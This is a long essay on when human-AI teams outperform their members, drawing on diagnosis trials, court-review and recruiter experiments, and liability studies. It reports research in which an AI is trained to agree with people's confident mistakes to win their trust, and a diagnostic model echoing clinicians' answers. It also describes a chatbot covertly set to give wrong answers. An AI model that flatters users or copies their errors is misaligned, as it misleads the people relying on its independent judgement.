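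| Example | Doctors' error on each kind | Algorithm's error on each kind | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly placed trust | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Well-placed trust, similar strengths | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Well-placed trust, different strengths | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Both worse on the first kind | 1.48 and 0.02 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.45 |

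Only the last two teams beat the algorithm. In the second example, the doctors are better on the second kind of patient and the team relies on them more there, but their advantage is too small to offset the loss from the weight they still get on the first kind. To beat the algorithm, doctors with these strengths would need to judge more precisely when to trust it. The last example shows that both partners can find the same patients difficult and still complement each other if the doctors are much better than the algorithm on the other patients.

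The general condition for beating a stronger algorithm is

*(H − A) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with the person's relative advantage,*

where *H* and *A* are the average errors of the human and the algorithm. The person's relative advantage on a kind of case is the algorithm's error minus the person's. The left side is the cost of listening to a weaker partner at all, and the right side is the benefit of listening at the right times. In the second example the cost is 0.125 and the benefit 0.100, so the team falls short by 0.025 grades. In the third, the benefit rises to 0.175 and the team gains 0.05.

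A perfect referee can outscore the AI even when the AI is better than the person on every kind of case. If the person is right 80% of the time on every kind and the AI is right 95% of the time, the referee would score 99%. Donahue and colleagues' impossibility result excludes this possibility by assuming that the team's error on each kind lies between the partners' errors. The result therefore applies when the person knows at most what kind of case they are facing and has no further clue about which of the two answers is right.

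The assumption can also fail when the task is to estimate a number. Suppose the true value is 100, the AI estimates 104 and the person estimates 90. A weighted average that gives the AI 80% of the weight is 101.2, which is closer to the true value than either estimate, even though the person was further off than the AI. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, shows that such an average helps when the person's estimate pulls the AI's towards the truth. A team that only chooses between the two existing answers can at best pick the more accurate one every time.

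Complementarity can leave some people worse off than if the human had decided their cases alone. In Donahue and colleagues' model, any team that beats both partners does no better than the unaided person on at least one kind of case. In the third example above, the doctors alone are off by 0.35 grades on the second kind of patient, but the team is off by 0.46. A hospital that looked only at the average would not notice that the algorithm made the results worse for these patients.

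### How much the errors overlap

*Error correlation* is how much the human and the AI tend to go wrong on the same cases. In the running example, independent errors mean that both partners are wrong in one case out of 100. If both were wrong in three, the person alone would be right in two cases and the AI alone in 17, so a warning sign would have to be 8.5 times as likely in those two cases as in the 17 to be useful. If the person were wrong in all five cases the AI gets wrong, they would have nothing to correct. The error correlation would then be 0.46, so a correlation well below 1 can rule out any improvement.

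The accuracy gap also remains when the partners make different errors. If they never failed on the same case, only the person would be right in five cases and only the AI in 20, so the required ratio would still be four.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, also conclude that a team cannot beat its better member when the partners' errors are highly correlated and the team can use only their two answers and each partner's confidence. This limit does not apply when the partners arrive at a new answer through discussion.

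*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence on how much human and machine judgements overlap. The researchers asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same 4,800 pictures. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the judgements of two people, two classifiers, or one of each.

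The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. These are correlations between the underlying scores that the model inferred for each category, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.46 above. They do show that the answers of a person and a classifier were more independent than those of two people or two classifiers.

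As a result, a classifier combined with a person could outperform two classifiers combined, even when each classifier was more accurate than the person. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity, which requires the mixed pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of classifiers. It happened only when the person and the classifier were fairly close in accuracy. A lower correlation between the two would allow a wider gap in accuracy, but their model predicts that even uncorrelated partners can be too unequal for the mixed pair to win.

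People's confidence ratings also helped. On the most distorted pictures, the mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the two answers, and 68.6% when it also used the person's confidence rating. Adding the classifier's confidence and a correction for the categories that each partner tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%. But a computer combined this information, after training on pictures with known answers. A person weighing an AI's advice against their own opinion may get much less out of the same information.

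### What the experiments found

The standard evidence on how human-AI teams perform in practice is the 2024 review mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone). It combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the team's score and that of whichever partner did better alone.

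| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human stronger | +0.46 |
| AI stronger | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |

Decision tasks asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, while creation tasks asked for open-ended content such as text or images. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effects and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it differs significantly from the loss on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine detail.

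If people had always accepted the AI's answer, the difference between the team and the AI alone would have been zero instead of −0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the loss probably came from people overriding the AI when they should have accepted its answer.

One study tested human-AI teams on two tasks, using the same interface and recruiting from the same pool of participants. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

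That may be true, but stronger partners also need less judgement to achieve complementarity. If we treat each task as a choice between two answers with independent errors, the hotel reviewers had to be 2.2 times as likely to keep their own answer when it was right as when it was wrong. The bird experts, who only had to improve on their own score, had to be 1.6 times as likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right as when it was wrong. A modest ability to tell good advice from bad could therefore have been enough for the bird task but not for the hotel task.

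The review may have little bearing on current systems. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that most of its experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's leading language models, and that results varied greatly between experiments. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 synthesis of experiments with generative AI, still found that teams fell short of the better partner on average. It also casts some doubt on the more encouraging half of the earlier result. In the experiments that tested the AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were.

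*AutoAnalysis* found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had included only three experiments with a fixed division of work, too few to tell whether it helped. The newer finding is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. But it fits the theory, since a person who handles only the parts they do better doesn't need to judge each of the AI's answers.

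Teams may also improve if people can learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), the published version of a reanalysis of the 2024 review, reports separate results for experiments in which the AI explained its answers. In those experiments, teams scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better partner when participants also got feedback showing the correct answers, and 0.31 below it when they did not. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, perhaps because people had less information to connect with the AI's successes and failures.

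The positive figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 effects and its margin of error includes zero. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about it. Learning to defer can bring a team up to the AI's level, but to exceed it, people must also learn the AI's weaknesses.

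### A counterexample from debt-collection cases

In a July 2026 experiment, weaker human partners generally improved on the AI when reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts grant to a plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 such requests in debt-collection cases each year and have about four minutes to check each one. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

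The researchers worked with the court to build an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It searches the case files, which average about 55 pages, and recommends a finding on whether each legal requirement is met. It also quotes and links to the supporting passages, so a reviewer can check the evidence without searching for it.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students were randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. The researchers compared the students' decisions with the majority answers of trained law students. The table gives the share of correct decisions for each of the seven requirements, based on 204 case reviews in each group.

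| Requirement | Human-alone score | AI-alone score | Team score | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and filing deadline | 78% | 87% | 88% | +1 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | +1 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | +3 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | +1 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | +2 |
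| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | +1 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | −2 |

The AI beat the unaided students on every requirement, and the team beat both on six of the seven. Averaged over the requirements, unaided students scored 88.4%, the AI alone 92.7% and the team 93.7%. Students with the assistant also spent 26% less time on each requirement. Their improvement over unaided students was statistically significant, but their one-percentage-point lead over the AI, only about two decisions out of 204, was not shown to be.

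The small gap between the partners probably helped. Students averaged 88.4% and the AI 92.7%, so if their errors were independent, students needed to be only about 1.7 times as likely to stand by their judgement when it was right as when it was wrong for the team to match the AI alone. They could use the passage the AI had cited to check which judgement was right. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students judged correctly.

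The average accuracy can mislead readers about how hard the task was, because most requirements were satisfied in most cases and two had no defects among the reviewed cases. A reviewer who marked everything as satisfied would have scored about 93.8%, practically the same as the team, but would have missed every defect. Students with the assistant found about 75 of the 89 defects, compared with about 67 for those without it, and raised fewer false alarms overall.

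Accuracy may even understate the assistant's benefit on the one requirement where the team scored below the AI. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 cases where the plaintiff asked for more than the complaint allowed, while unaided students caught 11. They also wrongly rejected about five more valid requests, so their accuracy was barely higher. A court that considered an excessive judgment worse than an unnecessary second look would value this result more than the small gain in accuracy suggests.

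Reviewers in the experiment had more time than court staff usually do, and staff under greater pressure might check fewer citations. But experienced staff might spot more of the AI's errors than the newly trained students did. The result also depends on the AI's lead being modest. If a newer model were right 99% of the time and reviewers' unaided accuracy stayed the same, the required ratio would rise from about 1.7 to 13.

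## How approval without checking becomes stable

A reviewer who could correct an AI's errors still has to find them, and that takes time. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a ten-minute check catches half of its errors. Checking 100 answers takes 1,000 minutes and catches 2.5 errors on average, so each error averted costs 400 minutes. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the same 1,000 minutes avert only half an error, and the cost rises to 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours of work. In general,

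*minutes per error averted = minutes per check ÷ (AI error rate × share of errors caught).*

| AI error rate | Check catches half of the errors | Check catches all of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 1% | 2,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| 0.1% | 20,000 minutes | 10,000 minutes |

This affects careful reviewers too. A reviewer who catches every error made by an AI with a 1% error rate spends 1,000 minutes per error caught, two and a half times as long as a reviewer who catches half the errors of an AI with a 5% error rate.

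The table leaves out any errors that checking introduces. If the reviewer also replaces one in every 100 correct answers with a wrong one, 100 checks of the 5% AI avert 2.5 errors and add 0.95, which raises the reviewing time per net error averted to about 645 minutes. With the 1% AI, 100 checks avert 0.5 errors and add 0.99, so 1,000 minutes of reviewing makes the work slightly worse.

### Why nobody gains by changing course

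In a hypothetical firm, the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, an undetected error costs $3,000, and a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute. A ten-minute check that catches half of the errors costs $10 and averts an expected loss of $15 (half of 1% of $3,000), so the firm would gain $5 per answer if its reviewers checked everything.

The reviewer has different incentives. If a tenth of the loss falls on them, perhaps through a smaller bonus, ten minutes of concentrated checking saves them an expected $1.50. Most people would approve the answer without checking it.

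Since approving takes very little time, the employer can set a pace of, say, one answer a minute. Allowing ten minutes would cost $9 more per answer and prevent no errors as long as reviewers kept approving without checking. At the faster pace, a reviewer who took ten minutes to check an answer would fall nine answers behind each time. The fast pace and the habit of approving without checking therefore each make the other sensible.

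The employer could try to fix this by allowing more time and rewarding careful work, but it would struggle to tell which reviewers were careful. When the AI has a 1% error rate, a ten-minute check changes one answer in 200. In the other 199 cases, a careful approval looks the same as a careless one. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1%, a check would avert only $1.50 in expected losses, so the employer would not pay $10 for it even if it could watch every reviewer.

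An employer may keep a reviewer who adds nothing because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, the law may forbid full automation. The reviewer can also be useful as someone to blame. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulators. A hospital that expects the doctor to take the blame has less reason to pay for checking, although the doctor has more reason to check.

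When users approve everything, the developer's best response is to make the AI more accurate, since nothing else raises the team score. Tools that help users find errors would not raise it, because nobody would use them. Each gain in accuracy makes checking even less worthwhile, so users keep approving everything and the equilibrium holds.

### Training an AI for the team's score

Bansal and colleagues studied this last step by training AI systems to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. In their accept-or-solve model, the person has the same accuracy on every case, trusts the AI's stated confidence and always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. The AI's accuracy therefore matters only on cases where it is confident enough for the person to accept its answer.

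The researchers trained classifiers on two artificial datasets and four real ones: two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. In the main tests, they assumed that the person never makes mistakes. On the hospital data, a simple classifier trained for the team was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained in the usual way, but the team's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760. The classifier trained for the team made more confident predictions, so the person had less work to do.

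The improvement is in expected payoff, which can rise without any more answers being correct because it depends on how much probability the AI gives the correct answer. When Bansal and colleagues instead counted the points the team's decisions would have earned, the new training lowered the score on all four real datasets. The study had no human participants, so the results also depend on the model of the person.

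If the person is less accurate than the AI on every case, accepting the AI's answer saves time and makes a correct answer more likely, so the person in the model always accepts. The person's skill then no longer affects the team's training objective, which becomes the expected payoff of the AI working alone.

A person may approve every answer even if they are more accurate than the AI on some cases. With the same penalties as in the earlier example (one point for an error and half a point for time), someone who is right 75% of the time should accept any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right. The AI's preferred answer to a yes/no question always meets that standard, so this person would accept it even when the AI was guessing.

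Training with the same objective can also have the opposite effect. On one of the credit datasets, where the person was assumed to make no mistakes and the AI was mediocre, training produced a classifier that was never confident enough for the person to accept its answers, so the person did all the work. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting confident answers without further thought can be dangerous in practice, because an AI with a good record may still fail in unexpected ways.

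*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) uses a less idealised model of the person. People in this model follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases on which it agrees with them.

If the AI is better than people on the cases they are unsure about, a developer can raise the team score by making the AI agree with people's confident answers, including the wrong ones. People would have ignored a correction to those answers anyway, and agreement makes them more willing to take the AI's advice on other cases. If the AI agreed with every confident answer, people would follow it on every other case. The final answers would then always match the AI's, so the team would score the same as the AI alone, and people's confident errors would lower both scores.

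Amin and colleagues propose switching between two AI models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other trained for accuracy where they are not. In tests on an image task, using real data on human accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. The tests simulated people's reliance on the AI using the same model of trust, so they do not show that real users would respond this way. The approach also leaves people's confident mistakes uncorrected.

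### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment on whether a better AI makes people less attentive. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview for a software engineering post, judging them only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested the applicants' mathematics, so he could score every decision.

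Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, a perfect AI, or one that was right about 75% or 85% of the time. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results below cover the 32 résumés that followed 12 practice ones, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Recommendations followed | Team score | Seconds per résumé |
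|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% accurate AI. This clear difference fits the idea that people pay less attention when the AI is better. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those without AI, so it did not measurably reduce their effort below the usual level. The number of sections they opened in each application did not differ significantly either.

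The effect on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point lead of recruiters with the worse AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). They also did better on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the recruiters interfered too much. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, but recruiters who used it scored 74%. They overrode about 26% of its recommendations, or roughly eight good overrides and 18 bad ones per 100 résumés. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right rejected 15% of its recommendations. The team therefore scored below the AI because of bad overrides, and the recruiters were far from a rubber-stamp equilibrium.

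Dell'Acqua's theoretical model could not have predicted this outcome, because recruiters in it never wrongly override the AI. They either follow it without effort or make an effort and find the correct answer with certainty. When the AI is better, they are less often unsure enough to make the effort, so they miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Combined accuracy can therefore fall as the AI improves, then rise again as the AI approaches perfection.

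Collins also notes that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two AIs. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other to have performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have mattered as much as the accuracy. The 53% figure in the table is also hard to reconcile with the scores. If it measures agreement with the AI's yes/no recommendations, recruiters must have corrected about 95% of the errors made by the 75% accurate AI, which is implausible for people who were right only 72% of the time unaided.

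### Rational inattention or automation bias?

Rational inattention is leaving evidence unexamined because the likely benefit of examining it doesn't justify the effort. Automation bias is accepting an answer despite available evidence that it is wrong. Both lead people to approve wrong answers, so counting approved errors doesn't show which one caused them. The same problem arises when physicians accept wrong AI advice.

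Recording what reviewers looked at can help separate rational inattention from bias. A reviewer who never opened a file may have decided it wasn't worth the time, while one who read the contradicting passage and still approved the answer is more likely to be biased. Researchers can also vary the stakes and the effort required. Rational reviewers should check more when errors have worse consequences for them, and they should catch nearly all errors that take no effort to see. If people keep approving answers that plainly contradict the evidence in front of them, even when they stand to lose a lot, rational inattention is a poor explanation. Researchers should also ask people how accurate they think the AI is, because someone who overestimates its accuracy may be reasoning sensibly from a false belief when they skip checks.

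In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which they do not consider inherently irrational. Across three experiments, they varied the stakes and the time available. The experiments used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

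In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, and they were more confident in their answers overall.

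In the third experiment, half of the 450 online participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When the chatbot was wrong, these participants overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were not simply more suspicious of it.

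This partly supports the rational account, since people scrutinised the AI more when they were paid for accuracy. But they also learned from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong, and the study cannot separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of the money. Participants still accepted 58% of the wrong answers they were given, but this is not clear evidence of bias. Some presumably tried to check the answer and failed, because checking one of these puzzles largely means solving it, and even with rewards and feedback people solved only 64.2% unaided.

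The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. If people accepted the chatbot's answers to avoid the effort of checking, time pressure should have increased acceptance. Instead, participants followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without it. This is only weak evidence against that simple rational account, because people who ran out of time could not adopt the AI's answer either. None of the three experiments showed participants clear contradicting evidence, so the results do not show how much of the acceptance was automation bias.

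### The legal risk of disagreeing

The law can make approval more attractive by punishing a wrong override more heavily than a wrong approval. Bettelheim's November 2026 article reports on a mock-jury study in *NEJM AI*, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions of the case, one of which did not mention AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

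When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, participants held the radiologist liable 72.9% of the time in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake. Telling participants about the AI's error rate reduced the share who held the radiologist liable.

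A doctor who expects such verdicts should demand stronger evidence before overriding the AI. If a wrong override is one and a half times as bad for the doctor as a wrong approval, overriding is worthwhile only if the doctor is more than 60% likely to be right, rather than 50%. But the study tested only missed abnormalities. It gives doctors a reason to accept the AI's alarms, which Bernstein worries will lead to unnecessary scans and tests. It does not show that doctors would be penalised for investigating something the AI missed.

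Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a similar effect in decisions about treatment. Their participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of chemotherapy, and rated the doctor's decision for reasonableness on a seven-point scale. Among 1,202 Americans, the average ratings were:

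| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. The doctor's decision scored above the midpoint of the scale in every version, even when the doctor disagreed with the AI. The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. These physicians also rated a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose as less reasonable than one who accepted it.

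Checking can reduce the legal risk of disagreeing. In a later mock-jury study, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had read a scan once after the AI flagged it and missed a brain bleed. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A doctor who wants to override the AI therefore has a reason to check first, but a second reading takes time that the employer may not allow.

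Bettelheim also reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If the shield covered doctors only when they followed the AI, it would make approval even safer for them, but if it also covered careful overrides, it would not favour approval in the same way.

### What would break the equilibrium

Rewards for catching errors can break this equilibrium if they are large enough. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, so small rewards may have been enough to make scrutiny worthwhile. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time and a ten-minute check catches half of its errors, a reviewer would find one error in every 200 checks. The reward for each error caught would have to equal 2,000 minutes' pay to cover the reviewer's time. The employer would also have to deduct pay for bad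 overrides, or reviewers could earn more by overriding indiscriminately.

Costlier mistakes also make checking more worthwhile. In the firm described earlier, checking a 0.1% AI would pay for itself if an undetected error cost more than $20,000. But higher stakes do not help a person who cannot find the AI's errors and can only substitute their own answer. In Bansal and colleagues' model, raising the penalty for errors makes people less willing to accept a worse answer to save time, but never makes it worthwhile to replace the AI's answer with a less reliable one.

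Visible failures work by changing what people believe about the AI. A reviewer who thought it was wrong in 1% of cases and now thinks 5% would expect to spend 400 minutes checking for each error averted, instead of 2,000. But people may adjust their beliefs too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on further diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the paid tasks had the same failure rates, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six.

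Participants in that experiment saw every failure, but reviewers who approve without checking learn of an error only if a customer, a patient or a later test reveals it. They may therefore go on believing that the AI is more accurate than it is.

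## Evidence from medical diagnosis

In the best-known early trial of diagnosis with a large language model, doctors who could use the model scored far lower than the model alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

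Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% over three runs of the same cases. A physician who had pasted in each case with a good prompt and copied the answer would probably have scored much higher than the typical physician in either group.

The physicians were under-using the AI, which is nearly the opposite of rubber-stamping. They did consult it, as all 22 surviving chat transcripts show. But Goh and colleagues had refined the prompt for the AI-alone runs, while the physicians wrote their own prompts. Some physicians may never have seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92%, and others may have seen one and kept their own answer. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

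GPT-4's 92% is a share of the points available, not the share of cases in which it named the right illness. Each case was worth 19 points, including 12 for listing findings that supported or opposed three possible diagnoses and two for the final diagnosis. A language model can write out such findings quickly and at length, which may have given it an advantage over physicians working under a time limit.

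### A workflow that puts the AI's answer in front of the clinician

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the prompting problem. They used the same cases and scoring, but replaced the open chat with a version of GPT-4 that had detailed instructions for working with a clinician. The model analysed the case, compared its diagnoses with the clinician's, and commented on each one. The clinician could then discuss the case with it.

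The trial had 70 clinicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other group, 43 clinicians first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could then revise their answers. The human-alone score came from their first answers. For the AI-alone score, the researchers graded 30 of the AI's analyses from the AI-first group, five for each case.

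| Condition | Mean score | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | −5 |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | −2 |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The paper's abstract gives the AI-alone score as 90%, which matches the median of 89.5%. The clinicians' scores are means, so the AI's mean of 87% is the right figure to compare them with.

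Both groups clearly outscored clinicians without AI. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because the human-alone and AI-alone scores were close to those in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but the instructions also told every clinician to paste in the whole case, so nearly all saw a full answer from the AI, which alone might explain much of the improvement. The participants were also more familiar with the technology. About 9% had never used generative AI, while 16% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used a language model.

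The difference between the teams and the AI alone was not statistically significant, but this does not show that their scores were equal. The data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a difference of several points. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap between the two groups of clinicians, and a gap of two or five points from an AI score based on 30 answers is much harder to detect. In the earlier trial, GPT-4's 16-point lead over physicians without it had a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. To show that two scores are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would still be unimportant, and show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

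Even identical scores would not have proved deference, because two answers can list different diagnoses and still earn the same marks on a 19-point scale. The clinicians' behavior also did not look like rubber-stamping. They averaged more than ten minutes per case, and 24 of the 27 in the AI-first group discussed cases with the AI after it had given its analysis. One of them pointed out that a patient the AI had called feverish had a temperature of only 99.6°F.

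When clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their combined score on the final diagnosis and next steps, out of four points, rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these two items. Everett and colleagues suspect that clinicians are more easily persuaded by an AI's answer when they see it before forming their own. If so, greater deference may have helped the AI-first group, since the AI performed better than the clinicians on these cases.

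### When the AI defers to the clinician

The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI in this trial, even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering them. Everett and colleagues compared 29 AI analyses from each group with the clinicians' first answers to the same cases. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the clinician's answers, and in 48% when it had. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

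This makes the trial harder to interpret. The AI-alone score comes from analyses the AI wrote without seeing a clinician's opinion, so it may not describe the advice that the other group received. If the AI repeated a clinician's mistake, its advice was worse than its score suggests, and the clinician would have taken the agreement as independent support. Final answers that match the AI's are therefore weak evidence that clinicians deferred to the AI, because the AI may have deferred to them.

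The sample covered only two of the six cases. The AI also always listed five diagnoses, so it may sometimes have added the clinician's ideas without dropping its own. Still, researchers who want to measure deference should record the AI's answer before showing it the person's.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

When an AI is usually right, a high team score is weak evidence that the doctor would have caught its mistakes. Several research groups have therefore deliberately given doctors wrong advice.

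In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in AI recommendations affect physicians trained to use AI. The 44 participants, recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

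The 11.6-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points, which is still well short of full delegation. Physicians given the flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the errors had made the AI's leading diagnosis wrong in all three cases and every physician had adopted it, the 90.5% would have fallen to about 45%, about three times the actual drop.

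Deference may not explain all of that fall. The comparison group had good advice, so a physician who ignored the flawed recommendations would still have been at a disadvantage. Qazi and colleagues had no unaided group, so they could not measure how much of the difference came from being misled and how much from lacking help.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI help. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, according to The Hospitalist. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used an ordinary AI model that explained its predictions.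 It fell by 11.3 points when they used a model that the researchers had made systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the drop, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023).

These clinicians were clearly misled, because they did worse than they had without AI. The biased model lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as the ordinary one raised it. On these figures, a hospital that could not tell which kind of model it was buying should expect to lose accuracy unless it had at least a 72% chance of getting the ordinary one.

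Errors in longer texts may be even harder to catch. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8% of the false statements and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

### Learning from outcomes

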